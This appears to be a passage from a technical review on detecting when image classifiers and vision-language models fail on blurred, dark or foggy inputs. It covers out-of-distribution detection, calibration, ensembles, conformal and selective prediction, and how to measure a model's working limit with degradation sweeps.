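The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second, weighted by α, is lowest when the network assigns equal probability to every class for each outlier. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* describes a variant for the energy score that penalises familiar images with high energy and outliers with low energy.

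Li and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of which was also trained to be uncertain about a large set of outlier photographs. This outlier exposure improved detection on most sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from the outlier photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images with covariate shift, which show known classes but look different from the training images. This is a serious drawback where input quality is a concern.

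A developer can also add an extra class for outliers, much like the "cannot tell" output in the cat, dog and horse example. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not reliably for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This suggests that an extra class trained on blurred pictures may not catch dark ones.

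### Larger models

Larger pretrained models are trained on far more images, so they learn more features that might distinguish an unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues tested models up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was trained on an internet-scale collection of images. Detection improved. With softmax confidence and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, this model wrongly accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD, compared with 77% for ResNet-50. But even the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best practical detector did worse.

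Part of the improvement comes from models having seen the "unfamiliar" images in training. In a comparison of 54 models, those trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, though their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was almost the same as that of comparable models. Broad training can therefore help, but how much depends on whether the training images resemble those the model will meet in use. Li and colleagues object separately to ensembles and Bayesian methods, which estimate uncertainty about the model's own weights.

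### Monitoring the network's internal activations

A monitor can also use activations from several layers instead of only the last one. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) does this for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The method treats the activations at five points in the ResNet as signals, like sound, and measures how their strength is spread over frequencies and scales. It also computes simple statistics such as the average and variance. A small network then uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the ResNet's answer is wrong.

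The monitor needed many examples of failure. Its training began with images that the ResNet had classified, some correctly and some incorrectly. Arunan J then added images rotated by up to 15 degrees, shifted by up to 10% or covered in noise, followed by adversarial images, which an algorithm alters slightly to cause errors.

Three training runs that differed only in their random starting values gave AUROCs of 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962 for detecting wrong answers, an average of 0.79. The second run was no better than guessing. A preliminary test on the smaller ResNet-18 gave 0.519. Arunan J acknowledges that the training is unstable and that the results cover only one dataset.

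The comparison with existing methods is also doubtful. In this study, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.505 for detecting errors on CIFAR-10, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 0.93 on the same dataset with a different network of similar accuracy. Such a large difference suggests a problem with the baselines, so the monitor's apparent lead of 25 to 30 points is weak evidence. Arunan J also took failures for both training and evaluation from the validation images, and any overlap between the two sets would make the monitor look better than it is.

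The proposed explanation also has only weak support. Arunan J suggests that activations change more abruptly between layers when the network makes a mistake. The measured change was 1.9% larger for wrong answers than for right ones. If the values follow bell curves, that difference, given their spread, would by itself produce an AUROC of about 0.55. When Arunan J removed the frequency measurements from the monitor, its AUROC rose from 0.909 to 0.958 in one run.

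### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Arunan J's monitor estimates whether the answer is wrong, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector estimates whether the input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated these as separate problems in 2016, and solving one would not solve the other.

Li and colleagues tested a language model that reads two sentences and determines whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its training sentences came from many kinds of writing, and the unfamiliar sentences came from image captions. Detectors based on the model's output accepted at least 95% of the unfamiliar sentences as familiar, which Li and colleagues count as a failure of detection. But the captions have the same three possible answers as the training sentences, so the model could be right about many of them. A user would want the detector to accept those.

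Developers also try to make models insensitive to changes that don't affect the correct answer. A network that handles blur well should give nearly the same output for a blurred picture as for the sharp one, so its output should carry little information about the blur. Li and colleagues point out that using the same output to detect such changes works against the goal of making the model insensitive to them.

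Models also make errors on familiar inputs. Suppose a model receives 900 familiar pictures and 100 unfamiliar ones. It is right on 90% of the familiar pictures and 80% of the unfamiliar ones, so it makes 90 errors on familiar pictures and 20 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector would reject exactly the 100 unfamiliar pictures. This would prevent 20 errors, but it would also discard 80 correct answers and leave the 90 errors on familiar pictures.

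## What uncertainty estimates can and cannot add

Someone who sends a model a blurred picture needs to know how likely the answer is to be wrong. Unlike out-of-distribution detectors, several methods estimate this by correcting the model's confidence or replacing it with a better number. Each relies on an assumption that blur or darkness can break.

### Missing information and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from information that the input does not contain. If blur turns a cat's face and a small dog's face into the same grey smudge, no network can tell them apart, however many pictures it was trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A network trained on few pictures of hairless cats may be uncertain about a sharp photograph of one, and training it on more such photographs would reduce that uncertainty. A steadier camera would remove the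 uncertainty caused by blur, so aleatoric uncertainty, which researchers often call irreducible, is irreducible only for a given input.

Blur mainly causes aleatoric uncertainty because it destroys detail. It can also cause epistemic uncertainty, since a network that was not trained on blurred pictures may not use the detail that remains. Darkness can also cause epistemic uncertainty. Ferdous's larger model was more accurate than the small one on dark food photographs, so some of the small model's errors came from failing to use information that the photographs still contained.

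Ordinary training can teach a network to report aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the training set includes many smudges that look alike, of which 70% are cats and 30% are dogs. If the network gives "cat" a probability of *p* for each of them, the average cross-entropy loss on the smudges is

$$-0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln (1 - p)$$

The average loss is 1.39 at *p* = 0.99 and reaches its minimum of 0.61 at *p* = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the confidence toward 0.7, which is how often "cat" is right.

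If the training set contains only sharp pictures, the loss has no term for blurred ones, so nothing in training determines the model's confidence on them. A developer can add that term by including blurred pictures in the training set, but it will cover only the kinds and amounts of blur included.

Researchers try to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately by comparing several predictions for the same input, for example from *M* different networks. The epistemic part is their disagreement,

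$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

where *H* is entropy, $p_m$ is the prediction of network *m* and $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction. In bits, entropy is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for an even split between two classes. If two networks both give "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.5, each has an entropy of 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. If one gives "cat" 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but each network's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits.

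The distinction has not held up well in tests. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) expected average entropy to detect errors best on familiar images and disagreement to detect them best on unseen classes. Average entropy generally did better on familiar images, but disagreement had no similar advantage on unseen classes. A developer therefore can't rely on these measures to distinguish an image that is too blurred from one that is unfamiliar.

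### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every class score by the same number *T* before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}}$$

The developer chooses the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled examples held back from training. Fitting this one number takes very little computation and never changes the predicted class. Confidence then usually matches accuracy more closely on inputs like the held-back examples, but there is no formal guarantee.

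The method works only if the correction also suits later inputs. Suppose a two-class network's scores typically differ by 4 on clear pictures, which gives a confidence of 0.98, but the network is right only 88% of the time. Setting *T* to 2 lowers the confidence to 0.88. If dim light then reduces the difference to 3 and the accuracy to 60%, the corrected confidence is 0.82, which is 22 points too high.

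Temperature scaling also does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With two classes, it can't change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. With three or more, it sometimes can. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.91, and scores of 2, 0 and −8 give 0.88, but at *T* = 3 the order reverses, with 0.58 for the first input and 0.65 for the second. Such reversals are rare in practice, according to Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*

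### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data, each from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of their probabilities. If three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, the ensemble gives it 0.65. Unlike temperature scaling, averaging can substantially change how inputs rank by confidence, because members disagree more about some inputs than others. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times as much computation and storage as a single network.

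Ensembles are not guaranteed to flag degraded inputs. They help if their members' predictions disagree on such inputs. But the members are all trained on the same images, so if those were all sharp, the members may make the same mistake on a blurred image, with high confidence.

Bayesian methods replace the single set of weights with a probability distribution over possible weights, given the training data *D*. The prediction is an average over that distribution:

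$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so developers average over a limited number of sampled sets of weights. Dropout does this without storing extra weights, by switching off random units and running the same network many times. Variational inference learns an average and a spread for each weight, which doubles the storage, and it also needs repeated runs.

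The resulting probabilities would be justified if the calculation were exact and the assumptions about the weights and the data were right. In practice, the calculation is approximate, and the usual starting assumptions about the weights include no information about how blur changes a picture.

### How calibration error grows with damage

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of these methods on shifted data. They damaged the images in two standard test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in 16 ways at five levels each, which gave 80 damaged versions of each set. The table shows the median calibration error (ECE) over these versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of them exceeded.

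| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling was nearly as good as an ensemble at the median, but much worse at the upper quartile. It worked when the damage was small, but its calibration error rose sharply as the damage increased. Ensembles did best overall on the image sets, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. On moderately or heavily damaged images, a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the standard one, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from its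 size. Variational inference did best on shifted handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on larger datasets. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse with more damage.

A more recent method reduces the problem considerably without extra networks. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, give each input its own temperature:

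$$T(x) = a\,(1 - q(x)) + b$$

Here *q*(*x*) is the share of calibration images whose confidence is no higher than *x*'s, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers fitted on the calibration images. An input with unusually low confidence gets a high temperature, which lowers its confidence further. Using a vision transformer, they fitted the method on clean CIFAR-100 images and tested it on damaged ones.

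| Severity of damage | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, quantile-adaptive scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.168 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.226 | 0.199 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.267 | 0.236 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.330 | 0.293 | 0.099 |

At the worst level, the new method's error was about a third of the error with ordinary temperature scaling, but more than four times the new method's error on clean images. Both results follow from the formula. The method amplifies a fall in confidence that has already happened, so it works well when damage lowers confidence, but not enough. If a network stays as confident on a dark picture as on its clearest ones, *q*(*x*) is close to 1 and the picture gets almost the lowest temperature available.

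### Evidential networks

An evidential network returns an amount of evidence for each class instead of only a probability. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, use a design that first estimates how common the input's features are among the training examples of each class. Multiplying this density by the number of training examples in the class gives a "virtual count" $n_j(x)$, and the probability of class *j* is

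$$p_j(x) = \frac{1 + n_j(x)}{\sum_l \bigl(1 + n_l(x)\bigr)}$$

Virtual counts of 18, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and horse give "cat" a probability of 19/24, or 0.79. If the counts are a tenth as large, the probability is 2.8/5.1, or 0.55. With no evidence, each class gets one third. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. It becomes narrower as the counts grow.

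The method depends on poor inputs having rare features. If a blurred whisker produces the same features as a plain wall, both get the same counts. Caprio and colleagues also note that the width of the Dirichlet distribution needs separate justification before anyone uses it as a calibrated measure of uncertainty.

They trained three such networks on clean handwritten digits and measured epistemic uncertainty from the range of their predictions. They then altered 2,000 test digits in three ways and compared the results with those of a Bayesian version. The AUROC measures how well each method distinguishes altered digits from clean ones.

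| Alteration | Evidential accuracy | Evidential AUROC | Bayesian accuracy | Bayesian AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of three pixels to the right | 61.7% | 0.925 | 59.7% | 0.875 |
| Random noise | 47.9% | 0.934 | 90.3% | 0.788 |
| Square covering the centre | 74.8% | 0.814 | 71.5% | 0.756 |

On noisy digits, the evidential networks' uncertainty estimates gave the best warning in the table, but their accuracy was the worst. A user who rejected uncertain digits would have avoided many mistakes, but would also have rejected noisy digits that the Bayesian networks could usually classify correctly.

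The evidential networks took 182 seconds of processor time to train, compared with 1,105 for the Bayesian networks. They produced probabilities for 128 images in 3.2 milliseconds, while the Bayesian networks took 14.6. With the uncertainty calculation included, the totals were 90 and 100 milliseconds, so most of the relative speed advantage disappeared.

Caprio and colleagues also built a version that needs less computation because it runs only one network, and it returns a range of probabilities. They widened the range until the three-network predictions should lie outside it by no more than 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit is mathematically guaranteed for new images that resemble the calibration images. On clean test digits the average distance was 0.023, which is consistent with the guarantee because the guaranteed average is also taken over possible calibration sets.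 On noisy digits it was 0.347. Caprio and colleagues warn that calibrating on clean images does not establish the guarantee for corrupted ones, and that training on corrupted images does not automatically extend it to them.

### Conformal prediction on dark images

That guarantee comes from a family of methods called conformal prediction. The basic form returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier and needs only some labelled calibration examples and a simple calculation.

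Suppose a developer runs the cat, dog and horse network on nine well-lit photographs and records the probability it gives the correct label for each. The lowest is 0.30, so for later photographs the developer returns every class with a probability of at least 0.30. Probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse give the set {cat}, while 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 give {cat, dog}.

If a tenth photograph comes from the same source, the probability the network gives its correct label is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It has a one in ten chance of being the lowest, and otherwise the correct label passes the threshold. This guarantees 90% coverage on average over calibration sets and new photographs, even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated.

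The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the same ten photographs is equally likely. If the first nine are bright and the tenth is always dark, some orders are more likely than others, and the ranks are no longer equally likely.

Suppose the camera in the invented example takes 100 dark photographs, and the correct label has a probability of at least 0.30 on only 45 of them. Coverage then falls from 90% to 45%. On one of the failures, a dark picture of a cat, the network gives probabilities of 0.08 for cat, 0.85 for dog and 0.07 for horse. The rule returns {dog}, which looks like a certain answer. If the probabilities had been 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the set would have contained all three classes, including the correct one, and the user could have seen from its size that the network was uncertain. Conformal prediction therefore gives a useful warning on dark pictures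 only if the network's probabilities respond to darkness.

Including dark pictures in the calibration set restores the overall 90% guarantee, but coverage on the dark pictures may still be lower. If 10% of all pictures are dark, coverage of 98% on bright pictures and 18% on dark ones still averages 90%. The developer can instead calibrate on dark pictures alone, which guarantees 90% coverage on them but usually makes the prediction sets larger. For several known kinds of damage, Caprio and colleagues calibrate their range separately for each kind and then use the widest range for all.

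### Answering only some inputs

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstaining, for example by passing the input to a person. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the answers but also lowers the share of inputs answered. A risk-coverage curve plots this error rate against the share answered, which is called coverage but differs from coverage in conformal prediction.

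*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) measured such a curve for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, using 15 to 18 frames per video, and stated its confidence.

| Confidence threshold | Share answered | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% |
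| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

The last row rests on 52 answers, one of them wrong.

Ortiz then removed two thirds of the frames, leaving six. With no threshold, the error rose from 23.6% to 27.4%. At a threshold of 0.71, the model answered 53.7% of cases, down from 63.7%, and the error among those answers stayed at about 9%. Average stated confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. From this small drop, Ortiz concludes that the model does not "know when it does not know".

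Neighbouring frames often show nearly the same thing, so losing two thirds of them does not necessarily remove two thirds of the useful information. Accuracy fell by only about four points and stated confidence by about three, and the threshold kept the error rate steady by rejecting more questions. In Ortiz's main example, the model needed to see how one dog held another down. With six frames, it answered wrongly with a confidence of 0.70, so the threshold of 0.71 would have rejected the answer.

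Ortiz has stronger evidence from a second test, which used the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. When the model received six frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of the chosen option fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The drop in accuracy is about 15 questions out of 300, so its exact size is uncertain.

### Plain softmax confidence is hard to beat

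The quality of a risk-coverage curve depends on the model's accuracy and on how well its confidence ranks its answers. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time. If its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could answer 80% of inputs with no errors, or 90% of inputs with an accuracy of 0.8/0.9, about 89%. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far real classifiers fall short of this ideal. They attribute the shortfall to causes including inherently ambiguous inputs, imperfect ranking and shifts in the data. Their results suggest that confidence scores can narrow the gap if they use the network's features or combine several models.

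Improving the ranking across many conditions has proved hard. Jaeger and colleagues compared plain softmax confidence with methods from four research fields on familiar, corrupted and unseen kinds of images. They averaged each method's error rate over all possible thresholds. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a small convolutional network had an average error of 9.3% with softmax confidence and 8.9% with ConfidNet, an added network that learns to predict whether the classifier is right. Averaging the softmax values over 50 dropout runs lowered the error to 8.1%. But with a vision transformer, dropout raised the error from 1.0% to 1.8%, and the Mahalanobis distance gave 1.6%.

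None of the dedicated methods beat the softmax baselines across the realistic range of failures. Methods designed for unfamiliar inputs did best when the new classes looked very different from the known ones, but softmax confidence clearly beat them on corrupted images. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also found that no advanced score consistently outperformed softmax confidence across its medical datasets, and *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still describes it as a strong baseline.

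Developers can accidentally weaken that baseline through rounding. When one class score is far above the rest, the computer may round the confidence to exactly 1, so all such answers tie. Jaeger and colleagues found that for the vision transformer on clean CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32 bits and 0.69 with 16 bits. The AUROC falls less if developers store the class scores at high precision or divide them by a temperature before the softmax.

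*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a small experiment, adds a statistical guarantee to selective prediction. Gogulapati trained one network on CIFAR-10 and compared ways of detecting its errors on clean images. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.923, and distance from the typical features of the predicted class had 0.822. Adding both the distance and entropy to softmax confidence lowered its AUROC to 0.881.

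Gogulapati then looked for thresholds that would keep the true error rate among accepted pictures below 5%, with 95% confidence across all 315 combinations of method, threshold and calibration set size. With 1,000 calibration pictures, the entropy score accepted 85% of the test pictures, and 2% of those answers were wrong. With 250, neither the distance nor the three-part score met the requirement at any threshold. The test is strict because the statistical bound drops below 5% only when a threshold accepts at least 171 calibration pictures with no errors, or more if there are errors.

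The guarantee again covers only pictures from the same source as the calibration set, so a threshold certified on clean pictures has no guarantee on blurred or dark ones.

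## Measuring a limit by degrading the input step by step

A developer who expects blurred or dark pictures therefore needs labelled examples of them, and can use those examples to measure directly how much blur or darkness the network tolerates.

A degradation sweep is an experiment that worsens one property of the input in steps and measures the model's performance at each step. The curve of performance against level of degradation is the model's degradation profile. The working range ends where the curve drops below the performance the job requires.

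Asking a model to predict its own accuracy takes less work than measuring it, but the predictions are often wrong. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) showed models three example questions with images at one level of damage and asked them to predict their accuracy. Of 25 open models, 24 predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, but 23 predicted too large a drop, often down to zero. With crowded images, all 27 models tested predicted too small a drop. Proprietary models predicted better, but no better than an estimate based on the average drop measured in the other open models.

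### The procedure

Suppose a network sorts items on a conveyor belt into glass, metal, paper and plastic, and its camera sometimes drifts out of focus. A sweep for focus has five steps:

1. Choose one property and a unit for it, here the width of the blur in pixels.
2. Reproduce the damage as the camera would produce it.
3. Take labelled photographs that the network has not trained on, and copy the whole set at each level, from no blur to so much that the network can only guess. Keep everything else the same, including the crop, the compression and the software version.
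4. Run the network on every copy, and record its accuracy, its kinds of error and its confidence.
5. Repeat the analysis for important subgroups, such as black plastic, and repeat any random step with several seeds (the numbers that start a random number generator).

The photographs should be a fair sample of what the camera sees, including ones that the network gets wrong.

### Why one averaged score hides the limit

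Researchers have run sweeps for years, mostly to compare networks. The best-known collection is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. For each corruption *c*, the score adds up a network's error rates over the five severities *s* and divides by the total for AlexNet, an older network:

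$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage. For ResNet-50 it was 76.7, but the values for individual corruptions ranged from 57 for changes in brightness to 89 for a blur like frosted glass.

Summing over severities loses even more information. Suppose one network scores 92%, 91%, 90%, 60% and 42% at the five levels of blur, and another scores 85%, 80%, 75%, 70% and 65%. Both average 75%, so they get the same corruption error. But if a job needs 90% accuracy, the first network works up to level 3, while the second doesn't work at any level.

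ImageNet-C has also become a weaker test of how well networks handle unfamiliar images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that today's huge web collections already contain blurred and compressed pictures, so good scores may show only that a network trained on such damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on their corruptions for much the same reason. This matters less to a developer measuring a limit, who needs to know how much blur the network tolerates, whether or not it learned that tolerance from blurred pictures.

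Swingler argued in 2022 that a model's degradation profile matters as much as its accuracy on clean images, and reported curves instead of a single score. For each kind of degradation, the curves show accuracy, the probability of the correct label, and that label's average rank among the 1,000 classes at each of the 30 levels. The rank shows whether the correct label is still near the top of the list after the network's first choice has become wrong.

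Some models reached the 50% failure point after very little degradation. Ninety black boxes, each two to five pixels on a side, changed 3% of the pixels and halved ResNet50's accuracy. Inception V3 fell to 50% with 7% of the pixels changed, and EfficientNetB0 with 8%.

These figures are flawed because Swingler used only photographs that ResNet50 already classified correctly, all 590 of them from the ImageNet training set. ResNet50's profile therefore starts at 100%, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich measured about 76% accuracy for the same design on ordinary ImageNet test photographs. If damage spoiled half of the right answers on ordinary photographs, accuracy would be about 38%, plus any wrong answers that the damage happened to correct. Accuracy would have fallen to 50% earlier, when the network had lost only about a third of its right answers. The failure points are still useful for seeing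 how a network responds to different kinds of damage, but they overstate how much damage it can tolerate.

### Reproducing the damage

Light passes through the lens, then the sensor adds noise, and then software processes and compresses the picture. A sweep should degrade the image in the same order, because blurring it after adding noise smooths most of the noise away.

Simulating darkness needs similar care because image files do not store brightness in proportion to light. Halving the stored value of a white pixel cuts the light it represents to about 21%. The code should therefore convert the picture to light levels, reduce those, and convert back.

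Cameras also differ in their hardware and processing. *A framework for the metrification of input image quality in deep networks* (Psarrou, Triantaphillidou and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers often train and validate networks on images from a few cameras, although the deployed system may receive images from many others. A sweep that imitates one camera's noise may therefore not predict the network's limit on images from another.

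Limits are easier to use when they are given in physical units. Bergstrom and Messinger (2024), in *Image quality and object detection performance*, varied resolution, blur and noise for object detectors and related the levels to standard imaging terms, such as the distance on the ground between neighbouring pixels. An engineer can compare that distance with a camera's specification, but can't do the same with a level such as "severity 3".

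For fog, the natural unit is visibility in metres. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, computed each pixel as

$$I = J\,t + B\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-3.912\,z/V}$$

where *J* is the light from the object, *B* is the light from the fog, *z* is the distance to the object and *V* is the visibility. The factor *t* is the share of the object's light that gets through. In their scenes the typical distance was 13.8 metres. At that distance, 42% of the light gets through when visibility is 62.5 metres, but only 3% at 15.6 metres.

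Five small vision-language models had to choose the name of a marked object from four options in up to 1,000 street and outdoor photographs. As fog thickened, accuracy fell halfway from its clean value to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres, depending on the model. The five fog severities in ImageNet-C correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. Accuracy at all five stayed within 5 points of its clean value, so a developer who tested only those levels would not have found the limit.

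The limits in metres depend on distances that another network estimated from each photograph. If those estimates are twice the true distances, the limits are also twice their true values.

Shrinking a picture can undo blur or noise before the network receives it. For example, blur ten pixels wide in a photograph 3,360 pixels across is one pixel wide after the photograph is shrunk to 336. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested eleven vision-language models on pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of a parrot. They estimated how strongly a picture's clarity affected whether the model's answer matched the picture. For three models that accept only small pictures, this estimate was near zero (−0.01 to 0.07) when they blurred or added noise to the full-size photographs, but 0.31 to 0.33 when they applied the same damage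 after resizing.

Vankadaru and DuTell recommend stating blur levels in pixels of the model's input. A faithful simulation should blur the picture before resizing it, as a real lens does, and a high-resolution camera can be further out of focus before it causes trouble. But if the developer reports the blur in input pixels, the limit remains useful after a change of camera.

### Choosing the levels

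The levels of degradation should range from one that has almost no effect to one that leaves the system guessing. Li, Klein and colleagues set their levels this way, following practice in experiments on human vision. A quick first pass with widely spaced levels finds the region where accuracy falls, and a second pass can then use closely spaced levels around the required accuracy. Experts can also set the levels by judgement, as the radiologists did for medical scans, but the steps may then be unequal.

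Testing a model on only the clean and the worst pictures misses how its answers change in between. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred pictures in steps and tracked each answer. At the strongest blur, one small model, Qwen-3B, gave the same answer as on the clear picture for 49.2% of questions, but it had kept that answer at every step for only 32.2%. For 17% of questions, the answer had changed and later changed back, so comparing only the two ends would have made the model look steadier than it was.

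### Errors and confidence at each level

Two kinds of image damage can lower accuracy equally but have very different consequences. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture Radiographs*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a network that detects fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. They altered 640 X-ray images, 295 of which showed a fracture, in several ways, including blur, noise, JPEG compression and CLAHE, a common contrast enhancement. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report at each level of degradation.

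| Alteration | Accuracy | Fractures missed (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| Strongest blur | 72.0% | 47 | 132 |
| Strongest JPEG compression | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |
| Strongest contrast enhancement | 77.0% | 136 | 11 |

Compression and contrast enhancement reduced accuracy to almost the same level. With compression, the network missed no more fractures than before but raised about five times as many false alarms. With contrast enhancement, it missed nearly half of the fractures. A hospital that uses the network for screening might accept the first result but not the second. (The article's text puts accuracy at the strongest compression above 81%, which disagrees with its own table.)

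Contrast enhancement is meant to help human readers, so a developer might not think of it as damage. Results from other tasks would also have given little warning. *How Does Image Quality Affect Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps?* (Scheeve, Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) found that five networks were fairly resilient to changes in contrast but susceptible to noise and blur.

The kinds of error also help explain the accuracy figures. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), vision-language models answered yes-or-no questions about pictures of simple shapes. As noise increased, they switched from "Yes" to "No", and accuracy fell toward zero, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that always answers "No" scores zero only if the right answer is always "Yes", and would score 50% if "No" were right half the time.

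The model's confidence belongs in the same record, because a limit matters most when the model's output gives no sign that it has been reached. At a visibility of 1.95 metres, four of Fauzan and Surya's five models were no more accurate than chance, yet their average internal confidence was between 0.68 and 0.84. The fifth model was underconfident throughout, but its confidence followed its accuracy.

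In the same sweep, the models gave a better signal when the list of answers included an option stating that the image was too unclear to decide. They chose this option more often as the fog thickened, and were halfway to always choosing it slightly before their accuracy had fallen halfway. When the option was a plain "I don't know" instead, one model reacted too late. A developer can therefore use a sweep to test the wording of a warning as well as to measure the limit.

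An overall average can also hide a group of inputs on which the network fails much sooner. Suppose 10% of the items on the conveyor belt are black plastic. At some level of blur, the network is right on 72% of those and 92% of everything else. Its overall accuracy is then 90%, which meets the requirement even though its accuracy on black plastic is well below it.

### From a profile to a limit

Measured accuracies jump around a little from level to level, so developers often fit a smooth curve to them. For the network that sorts glass, metal, paper and plastic, suppose the best fit is

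$$a(x) = 0.25 + \frac{0.97 - 0.25}{1 + e^{(x - 4)/0.6}}$$

where *x* is the width of the blur in input pixels. The lowest value, 0.25, is the accuracy from guessing among four materials, and the highest, 0.97, is the accuracy on sharp pictures. The midpoint is 4, where accuracy is halfway between them, at 0.61. The 0.6 sets the width of the fall, and a smaller number would make it steeper.

If the job requires an accuracy of 0.90, solving for *x* gives

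$$x = 4 + 0.6 \ln \frac{0.97 - 0.90}{0.90 - 0.25} = 2.66$$

The same curve crosses 50% at 4.38. Setting the limit at the 50% failure point would let in pictures that are far too blurry for this job.

The formula suits networks whose accuracy stays steady at first and then drops quickly, but not all networks behave this way. In the scaphoid study, blur of 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 pixels gave accuracies of 92.0%, 90.3%, 84.2%, 80.8% and 76.3%, with hardly any flat part at the start. In such cases, it is safer to draw straight lines between the measured points. If a hospital required 85% accuracy, the line between 90.3% and 84.2% would put the limit at a blur of about 0.9 pixels. The formula's lowest value also needs checking against the data, since accuracy can fall below the level of guessing, as it did on the yes-or-no questions.

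### How many images a level needs

The limit of 2.66 treats the fitted curve as exact. With a finite number of photographs, true accuracy at that level could easily be below 0.90. A cautious developer instead asks for the lower end of a 95% interval to reach 0.90. A standard formula for it, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

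where $\hat{p}$ is the observed accuracy, *n* is the number of photographs at that level and *z* is 1.96. With 400 photographs, the network needs 372 right answers, or 93%. The curve predicts 93% at a blur of 2.3, so the usable limit moves from 2.66 to about 2.3.

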